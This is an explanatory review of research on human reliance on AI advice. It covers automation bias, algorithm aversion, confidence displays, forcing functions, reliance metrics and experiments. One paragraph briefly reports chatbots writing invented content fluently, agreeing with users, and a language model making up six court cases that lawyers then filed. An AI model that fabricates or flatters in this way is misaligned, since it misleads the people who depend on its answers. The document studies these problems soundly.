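# Confidence displays, forced first judgments and feedback as ways to improve reliance on AI advice

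## How reliance on AI advice goes wrong

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person decides. For example, a radiologist rates a scan with a program's suggested rating beside it, or a programmer keeps or deletes code that a chatbot wrote. Because the person makes the final decision, good advice does not guarantee a good outcome. People accept wrong advice when they could have caught the mistake, and they overrule advice that was right. The remedies researchers have tried include showing users how confident the model is, making them think before they see or accept its advice, and telling them afterwards which answer was right.

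### The judge and the adviser

Psychologists studied how people take advice long before AI systems gave it. In their standard experiment, the judge–advisor system, a judge answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then decides alone whether to change her own. The questions are usually numerical. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives as examples the year the Suez Canal opened and a person's weight, guessed from a photograph, and describes how researchers later used AI systems as advisers. How far the judge moves towards the advice shows how much weight she gave it. If she starts at 1850, sees 1870 and settles on 1860, she has moved 50% of the way.

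People tend to favour their own answer over an adviser's, a habit psychologists call egocentric advice discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the adviser's answer when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Yet a person whose adviser is equally accurate, and errs independently, does best by averaging the two answers, and a more accurate adviser deserves more than half the weight. Not knowing how good the adviser is does not fully explain the habit. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026), participants leaned towards their own judgment even when the experimenters had told them how they compared with the adviser.

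Most experiments with AI advisers have kept the two-step format, in which people answer first and then see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used this format, and four, some of them part of larger multi-study papers, showed the advice together with the task. The two-step format lets researchers see what the advice changed, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from people who had committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which many users of real software never do.

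### Four cases, and what to call them

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes reliance, the observable act of following an AI's advice, from trust, an attitude of willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. People often have one without the other. A clerk may follow a program she distrusts because checking it would take an hour. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for reliance that are unrelated to trust. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people can also report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

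Advice is right or wrong, and a person follows it or rejects it, which gives four cases:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance thus requires following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which a person can do only by telling them apart in each case. Some writers use "overreliance" to mean more than following wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also counts handing a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. The narrower meaning is easier to score, provided that someone knows the right answer.

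How often a person follows an AI is a poor guide to whether she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Suppose a program answers 30 yes/no questions and gets 20 right, and a user follows it 20 times and overrules it 10 times. She gets all 30 right if she overrules the ten wrong answers, but only 10 if she overrules ten of the right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same range, from 33.3% to 100% accuracy, and concludes that it is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as the AI is right.

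The table leaves out what the person would have done alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation in which medical residents assessed breast images, scored an answer as biased when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule also counts an answer as biased when the resident would have made the same mistake without the AI. Telling whether the advice caused an error requires a record of the person's unaided answer.

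### Two meanings of "calibration"

Writers on this subject use "calibration" for two properties, one of the model and one of the person. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This definition makes sense only over many answers, because whether a single answer is right or wrong doesn't show that 80% was a bad figure.

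Applied to a person, calibration means that her reliance matches the quality of the advice. Researchers disagree about how to test for that. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs that reliance is excessive:

- people accept the system's suggestions more often than the system is right;
- they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones;
- they accept wrong suggestions, where they would have been correct alone, more often than right suggestions where they would have been wrong.

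A user can show none of the signs listed above and still rely on AI advice badly. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a user accepts 70 of its answers at random. On average, she accepts 49 right answers and overrules 9 wrong ones, for a score of 58. She would have scored 70 by accepting every answer. Her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but she has no idea which answers to accept.

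A person's calibration can differ from the model's. A well-calibrated model doesn't help a user who ignores its percentages, and an expert may tell good advice from bad without seeing a percentage.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, which produces overreliance. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation research. The best-known demonstration of automation bias with AI advice comes from breast imaging.

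Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

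Inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had five readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the AI when its suggested category was too high.

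The size of these drops should be interpreted cautiously. Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the readings. A more basic limitation, which the researchers acknowledged according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, is that they never had the radiologists read without AI. Accuracy varied with the advice, but without that baseline the experiment cannot show how many of the mammograms with wrong advice the radiologists would have misread on their own, or how much harm the advice did compared with no advice.

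*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readings with and without AI, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. For scans on which the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave a verdict of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. This result is more encouraging about expertise than the mammography result, though it comes from very few readers.

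An AI program can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a flag as a sign that there was no cancer.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that competent people defer like this partly because their time and attention are limited, and when checking an answer takes more of either than they can spare, they accept it by default. They argue that chatbots worsen the problem because their prose is equally fluent and confident whether its content is true or invented, and because they tend to agree with their users. Their examples include lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up.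 But this deference may have less to do with machines than the name "automation bias" suggests. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their diagnoses suffered to a similar extent.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also rely on AI advice too little. Ibrahim and colleagues note that Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology distinguished "disuse" of automation from "misuse", and that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named one form of disuse "algorithm aversion" in 2015. It means rejecting a program's advice when one would have accepted the same advice from a person. For example, a sales planner might see a forecasting program miss badly one month and go back to her own forecasts, although hers miss more often. She is right that the program erred but wrong to abandon it, because the choice should depend on which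 of the two errs less.

Past errors are one cause of underreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues also name overconfidence in one's own ability, advice without intelligible reasons, and dislike of automation. Some underreliance is unrelated to algorithms. Participants in the studies that Bailey and colleagues pooled routinely discounted their advisers' advice, so a user who gives an AI too little weight may be treating it as people treat advisers in general.

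A medical trial that Sánchez reviews shows how hard it is to diagnose underreliance from results alone. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts and never seen the best suggestions. The trial did not measure which, so it is only a possible example of underreliance.

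### Anchoring, or why the order matters

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from a starting answer, even a poor one. Tversky and Kahneman described the effect in the 1970s. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists it among the causes of advice discounting, because the judge anchors on her own first estimate, gives the advice too little thought, and revises too little.

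When people see the AI's advice before forming their own judgment, the advice can become an anchor. A radiologist who sees a suggested category before looking closely at the image may start from that category and ask whether anything speaks against it, rather than ask what the image shows. If she stops too soon, she ends up near the AI's answer and adds little of her own judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its definition of reliance on the assumption that people can make their own prediction and do not anchor solely on the AI's, because reliance is hard to conceive of without that assumption.

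If anchoring works in this way, seeing the advice first pulls people towards overreliance, and answering first pulls them towards underreliance. The better order should then depend on how good the AI is compared with the person, and on which kind of mistake is worse.

### Three remedies

A confidence display is any number, colour, highlight or phrase that tells the user how likely a particular piece of advice is to be right. After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed in the RSNA release that systems show the probability of each output. Such a display is meant to reduce both overreliance and underreliance. A low figure should prompt the user to recheck the evidence, and a high one should make her hesitate before overruling the machine. The assumption is that people misjudge advice because they cannot see which pieces of it are unreliable. For the display to work, the model's confidence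 must be calibrated, or at least higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and the user must read the figure and act on it. A high figure on a wrong answer could make overreliance worse.

Cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, are steps built into a task to reduce overreliance by making people think before they see or accept advice. People may have to record their own answer, wait some seconds, or press a button to ask for the AI's advice. The premise is that people accept advice quickly and intuitively, and that an interruption switches them to slower, analytical thinking. Recording an answer first also gives people an anchor of their own and makes any disagreement with the AI visible, so they have to resolve it. Existing psychological knowledge suggests two objections. First, having their own anchor can lead people to discount advice, so this step may replace overreliance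 with underreliance. Second, thinking harder helps only people who know enough to find the error. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does.

Outcome feedback tells a person after a decision whether she, the AI or both were right. It too aims to correct both failures. Someone who overrates herself learns how often she overruled good advice, and someone who overrates the AI learns how often it errs. In ordinary work, people often don't get this feedback. Sánchez cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it without anyone recognising how badly it performed, because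 each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time. Feedback would give them the overall record they lacked. But it would also make the AI's mistakes more visible, and seeing a vivid mistake is what makes the sales planner return to her own, less accurate forecasts.

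## What better reliance can gain

How much a remedy can help depends on how accurate the AI is and on whether the person's mistakes overlap with the AI's. Some remedies can also do harm, because making people doubt wrong advice may make them doubt right advice too. Simple arithmetic shows when the harm outweighs the gain.

### Three benchmarks

Researchers compare the decisions people make with AI advice against those of the person alone, the AI alone, or both, and these comparisons can lead to different verdicts. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of scans, a program on 90%, and the radiologist using the program on 87%. The program helped the radiologist but would have made fewer errors alone. Doing better than both the person and the AI alone is called complementary performance. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes complementing the AI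 as a central promise of keeping a human in the loop. This standard is demanding, and according to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, many studies have found that people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone.

The right benchmark depends on which alternatives are available. Where the law requires a human decision, the AI cannot decide alone, so an improvement on the unaided person is worth having. Where an organisation could automate the task, it needs a reason other than accuracy, such as accountability, to keep a person whose involvement lowers accuracy.

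### The break-even ratio

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is right, and *w* the chance that the final decision is right when the AI is wrong. Then

team accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

In a yes/no task, *c* is how often the person follows right advice and *w* is how often she overrules wrong advice. With more than two options, *w* can be lower than how often she overrules wrong advice, because she may replace one wrong answer with another.

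Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and doctors end up right 95% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Their team accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 88.5%. The hospital then makes them record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. They now end up right in 50% of the cases the AI gets wrong, but they also become a little more stubborn, so when the AI is right, they end up right 92% of the time instead of 95%. Team accuracy drops to 87.8%, even though the doctors catch more of the AI's errors.

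In general, a remedy that raises *w* by Δ*w* and lowers *c* by Δ*c* changes team accuracy by (1 − *a*)Δ*w* − *a*Δ*c*. It helps only if

Δ*w*/Δ*c* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the AI gives for each wrong one. The hospital's remedy had a ratio of 20 to 3, or about 6.7, but needed one above 9.

| AI accuracy | Break-even ratio | Right advice a remedy can afford to spoil if it corrects 10 more of every 100 wrong answers |
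|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 3.3 of every 100 right answers |
| 90% | 9 | 1.1 of every 100 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.5 of every 100 |

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a remedy that makes people more sceptical to improve their decisions overall. This matters most for cognitive forcing functions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which forcing functions reduced reliance on right predictions as well as wrong ones. A good confidence display is supposed to raise both *w* and *c*, in which case it has no break-even ratio to meet.

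The same ratio determines whether a person improves on the AI's accuracy. Team accuracy exceeds *a* only if *w*/(1 − *c*) is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the AI is 95% accurate and a person corrects half of its errors, they must overrule less than about 2.6% of its right answers for the team to be more accurate than the AI alone.

Two things can lower the break-even ratio. First, the formula counts every mistake equally, but a missed cancer may be much worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as bad as overriding a right one, the ratio is divided by *k*. Second, the formula should use the AI's accuracy on the cases where the remedy applies. If a hospital asked for a first diagnosis only where the AI's calibrated confidence was 60%, the ratio would be 1.5, even if the AI were right 95% of the time overall.

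### The ideal rule for using a confidence score

When a person and an AI disagree, the person should follow the AI if it is more likely to be right. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) use this comparison to define appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is more accurate than humans. If some mistakes are worse than others, the person should instead choose the answer with the higher expected value.

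No one can achieve appropriate reliance in every case without knowing the answers. For example, a doctor is 70% sure that a patient has a fracture, and an AI gives 80% confidence that there is none. If the two err independently and half of such patients have fractures, the odds that the AI is right are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, or 12 to 7. The doctor should follow the AI, which will be right in about 63% of such disagreements. In the other 37%, a researcher who scores each case by its outcome will record overreliance, although the doctor made the best choice she could.

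The rule improves on always following the AI only if there are recognisable cases in which the person is the better judge. Suppose a well-calibrated AI gives 95% confidence on 60 of 100 cases and 65% on the other 40. It gets 57 and 26 of them right, for a total of 83. Its user gets 75 right alone, but her 75 can be spread in different ways:

| | 60 cases at 95% AI confidence | 40 cases at 65% AI confidence | Total right |
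|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 26 | 83 |
| User who finds the same cases hard | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Ideal rule with this user | 57 | 26 | 83 |
| User who finds different cases hard | 39 | 36 | 75 |
| Ideal rule with this user | 57 | 36 | 93 |

A user who finds the same cases hard as the AI does is less accurate than the AI in both groups, so with only the display to go on, her best rule is to follow the AI every time. The display correctly shows that the AI is unreliable on 40 cases, but she is even less reliable on them. She can gain only if something else, such as her own confidence, identifies cases within a group where she does better than the AI. A user who is good at the AI's hard cases gains ten correct answers from the same display, although she is no more accurate overall than the first user.

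*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured how much the mistakes of people and AI models overlap on questions about AI safety. The most common answer among three human raters was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI was right on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.1% to 79.1%, depending on the model. Choosing perfectly between two AI models would have worked less well, at 74.9%, because the models' errors were more strongly correlated (0.60, against 0.41 between people and a model).

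Better reliance could gain at most about 13 points over the AI alone, and probably much less. If two people answered yes/no questions by tossing separate coins, at least one of them would be right 75% of the time, but when they disagreed there would be no way to tell which one was right. Some of the cases in which only the human raters were right must be similar lucky guesses.

The most that better reliance can gain also varies by task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorted items by whether the person, the AI, both or neither answered correctly when working alone. On the Hidden Agenda dataset, people and the AI disagreed on about 60% of items, and their errors hardly overlapped. Across the datasets, though, people could correct the AI on relatively few items. A user has to find those few without changing the many answers that the AI already has right, which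 is the break-even problem again.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

The ideal rule compares the user's and the AI's chances of being right in the case at hand. The user has only two confidence figures, each an average over many cases. Following the higher figure can lead to worse decisions, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

In a hypothetical set of 200 yes/no cases, an AI's confidence is 90% on half of them and 60% on the other half. It gets 90 of the first 100 right and 60 of the second. Its user is 78% sure of every answer, and she is right 78% of the time. She gets all 100 cases right where the AI's confidence is 90%, but only 56 of the other 100.

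| | 100 cases at 90% AI confidence | 100 cases at 60% AI confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 60 | 75% |
| User alone | 100 | 56 | 78% |
| Follow whichever is more confident | 90 | 56 | 73% |
| Best choice in each group | 100 | 60 | 80% |

If the user follows whichever of the two is more confident, she takes the AI's answer on cases where she is always right and her own answer on cases where the AI is better, so she is less accurate than either she or the AI would be alone.

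Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless it defers to the same party almost every time. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. It still allows a guarantee for collaboration in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors.

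In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational user becomes more inclined to decide "yes" as the AI's confidence in "yes" rises. They prove that in some situations, no user who behaves this way can make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated AI.

The 200 cases are such a situation. Suppose the user thinks the answer is yes. If the AI puts the chance of yes at 10%, its confidence in no is 90%. She never errs on cases where the AI is that confident, so the answer is yes. If the AI puts the chance of yes at 40%, it is slightly more likely to be right than she is, so the answer is probably no. To do as well as possible, she would have to decide yes at 10% and no at 40%. Nobody would read a percentage that way, and calibration gives her no reason to, because it guarantees only that the AI's figures are right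 on average over all users' states of mind, not for a user who already leans towards yes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. Write *h* for the user's confidence in yes before she sees the advice, and *b* for the AI's confidence in yes. The AI is perfectly aligned with her if

P(yes | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(yes | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′.

Alignment requires that when the user and the AI are both at least as confident of yes in one group of cases as in another, yes is the correct answer at least as often in the first group. If alignment is perfect, the best policy is among those a rational user could follow. Small violations of alignment make her decisions only slightly worse.

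The proposed fix is multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness that makes confidence figures accurate within each of several groups as well as overall. Here the groups are the levels of the user's confidence. The system would calculate how often the answer was yes when this user leaned towards yes and the model's raw figure was 10%, and it would display that frequency. In the 200 cases, it would replace 10% with 100%. The system needs records of past cases at each level of confidence. It also needs the user's confidence before it can display anything, so the user has to judge the case first.

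Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 answers from 471 people in four tasks. People adjusted their confidence toward the AI's figure, as the theory assumes. People with advice did better than the AI alone in only one task, identifying cities from photographs, which also had the best alignment. Alignment was worst in a task about predicting incomes, where people with advice performed almost exactly as well as the AI. The researchers warned that a comparison across four tasks cannot show that better alignment would improve decisions within any one of them.

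Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran that experiment in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, with 703 people playing a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and said how confident they were. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated for all three main groups, but the researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. In the group with the poorest alignment, when a pile had more red cards than the AI's confidence implied, the cards shown tended to include too few red ones.

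When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by about 15 percentage points or more. But the researchers produced this difference by controlling which cards from the pile players saw, which a software designer cannot do. To test a practical remedy, they gave a fourth group multicalibrated figures from the AI and the same biased selection of cards as the group with the poorest alignment. The worst violation of alignment shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong where the first guess had been right and weak where it had been wrong.

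Alignment may also help users learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how much a decision-maker loses while she works out the best policy from experience. Without alignment, she has to learn what to do for every combination of her own confidence and the AI's. If she has four levels of confidence and the AI can give 100 different percentages, there are 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she only has to learn four thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence, and decide yes when the AI's percentage is above the threshold for her level.

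In the worst case, her total loss over *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to √(|*H*| · |*B*| · *T*), where |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of confidence levels that she and the AI use. Under perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep the loss to the order of √(|*H*| · *T* log *T*), however many confidence levels the AI uses. Both results assume an ideal learner who finds out the right answer after every decision. A radiologist who never hears her patients' outcomes cannot learn the thresholds, even with alignment.

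### Whether checking is worth the effort

Real users often accept advice without checking it, rather than weighing every piece as assumed so far. Cognitive forcing functions are based on the premise that this overreliance is a cognitive bias, which explanations can worsen because their mere presence raises people's trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue instead that people decide, perhaps unconsciously, whether checking is worth the effort. If they are right, people should rely less on wrong advice when checking gets easier or a right answer is worth more to them, even without cognitive forcing.

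Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile if (1 − *a*)*ds* > *k*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *d* is the chance that a check finds and corrects an error, *s* is the value of a right answer to the person, and *k* is the effort of checking. With a 95% accurate AI and checks that catch half its errors, a right answer has to be worth more than 40 times the effort of a check, so someone who accepts everything from such a system may be making a sensible choice. If a display shows that confidence in one answer is only 60%, a right answer there has to be worth more than 5 times the effort. A confidence display can therefore reduce overreliance by showing people which answers are worth checking.

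Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to find the true exit among four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following it.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. Explanations that highlighted the path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, though the researchers had expected an effect in medium ones. They did reduce overreliance in the hardest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided. Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more overreliance than highlighted paths and were no better than no explanation. When the highlight turned blue after crossing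 a wall, participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version.

In an experiment with 114 people, participants also relied less on wrong AI suggestions when each maze they solved correctly earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

These results suggest that overreliance is not an inevitable flaw in human thinking. They don't rule out bias, since people can respond to incentives and still be anchored by what they see first. Forcing functions also fit both accounts, because Vasconcelos and colleagues regard them as a way of changing how much effort thinking takes. If the software makes a doctor spend 30 seconds on a case, she saves less effort by accepting the AI's answer without thought.

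Explanations were also unusually easy to check in the mazes. Every wrong explanation contained a visible error that anyone could recognise without expertise. A chatbot's fluent argument for a false diagnosis may contain no such visible error, and checking it can take as long as making the diagnosis. When checking takes that long, the cost-benefit account itself predicts that explanations will not help.

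### Measuring reliance

Researchers need to measure whether a remedy improved people's judgment of advice or just made them follow more or less of it. Most of the common measures are simple fractions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out several of them, and Raees and Papangelis counted how many of their 22 experiments used each.

| Measure | Definition | Experiments using it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of final decisions that are right | 16 |
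| Overreliance | Share of wrong advice that people accept | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | Where the person was first wrong and the AI right, share of cases in which she ends up right | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | Where the person was first right and the AI wrong, share of cases in which she ends up right | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | Share of final decisions that match the AI's | 8 |
| Switch fraction | Where the two first disagreed, share of cases in which the person moves to the AI's answer | 8 |

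Agreement with wrong advice is the most direct measure of overreliance, but the rate of agreement depends on the task. Someone who ignores the AI and guesses will agree with half of its wrong answers if there are two options, and with a quarter if there are four. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their mazes four exits for this reason. The measure also counts errors that the person would have made alone.

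Schemmer (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance to deal with this problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes them as ratios. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right in 20 cases, and she switches to the right answer in 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%. In 10 other cases she starts out right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 7, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. The two figures need to be read together, because someone who always switches has a relative AI reliance of 100% but a relative self-reliance of 0%, and the reverse is true of someone who never switches. In a yes/no task, the two figures add up to about 100% for a person who switches at random. Hers add up to 130%, which shows that she can tell good advice from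 bad to some extent.

An experiment on explanations shows why researchers should report both figures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that participants who saw similar examples alongside the advice had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw which features had influenced the AI's advice. But the examples also lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. A researcher who reported only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples, even though they may mainly have made people more compliant.

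Combined scores can hide the same thing, because people can raise them just by following more advice if enough of it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

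Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both require people to answer before seeing the advice, so they cannot measure reliance when the advice appears together with the task. They also leave out cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, even if the person then changes their answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures how much poor reliance lowers a person's score. It defines her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. The framework compares her score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the better of the person's score alone and the AI's score alone, and she has to beat it to achieve complementary performance. The benchmark is the upper limit, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the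 more promising of the two answers. The framework then uses the best score anyone could get at her actual reliance level to divide her shortfall from the benchmark into two losses. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the baseline is 80 points, the benchmark is 90, and a user scores 82. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as often as she does would score 88. She therefore loses 2 of the 10 available points through her reliance level and 6 through poor discrimination. Telling her to trust the AI more or less could recover at most 2 points.

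The framework's developers reanalysed earlier experiments, and the split changed how the results could be interpreted. In a task about spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their answers, so the experiment could hardly have produced complementary performance, whatever help people received. In another experiment, people answered questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

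The source of that loss is more certain than its size. The main analysis estimated the benchmark from the same answers the benchmark was meant to judge, which gives the ideal decision-maker some knowledge that no real person could have. The developers report that their conclusions held with a more conservative estimate.

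## Experiments on showing a model's confidence score

Confidence scores are meant to help people decide when to follow AI advice. In experiments, the scores have often changed which advice people follow, but have improved their decisions much less reliably.

### Pilots and icing

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an early test of a confidence display, using a neural-network program that helps pilots detect and handle ice, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the program was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to slides from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, the display showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

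Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response didn't work, and they estimated the program's accuracy more precisely. An overall reliability figure shows how often the program errs, but not whether it is likely to be wrong now.

Later results are mixed. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (2022) lists other successes, including a memory aid that helped people more when it displayed its uncertainty. But in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which tested automated advice on managing uncrewed vehicles, confidence information did not help people use the advice more accurately, speed up their decisions or reduce their workload. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that participants in earlier experiments that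 found a benefit from graded warnings were doing a second task by hand while they received the warnings. Someone with two tasks has less time to check advice and may depend more on the score. This would fit the result for the pilots, who also had to fly an aircraft.

People can also ignore a score displayed on the screen. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020), participants looked for potholes with a drone, either by eye or by leaving the inspection to the software. In bad weather, an on-screen indicator showed a large drop in the software's reliability. Participants who got no further prompt kept using the software, although they would have done better by eye. Other groups got an extra cue when their behaviour suggested misplaced trust. These groups distinguished potholes better in the bad weather, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly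 between the groups.

### Better-placed reliance, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores on 72 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes of each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with how many in ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. These numbers gave the workers some of an expert's background knowledge.

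After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 more. She made her own prediction, saw some information about the AI's prediction, and then chose one of the two as her final answer. If she could see that the two predictions agreed, the software entered the shared answer for her. She then learned whether she and the AI had been right. She earned 5 cents for each right final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

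The researchers varied three things independently, a 2×2×2 design that gave eight groups of nine people:

- Half of the workers saw the AI's confidence, as a statement that its prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people.
- Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing it.
- Half worked with an AI that used all eight attributes. The others knew that their AI lacked marital status, the most informative one.

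The AI's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Its confidence could range from 50% to 100%, and the researchers drew eight cases from each ten-point band. This sample had a larger share of hard cases than ordinary test data, so the AI was right 75% of the time in the experiment, compared with 84% on that data.

Showing the score changed reliance much as the researchers had hoped. Workers who saw it chose the AI's prediction more often overall, and the increase came almost entirely from cases where the AI's confidence was above 80%. When confidence was below 60%, they seemed to choose the prediction slightly less often than workers without the score. Workers without the score chose the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level, despite getting feedback after every case. The pattern was the same whether or not workers could see the prediction itself.

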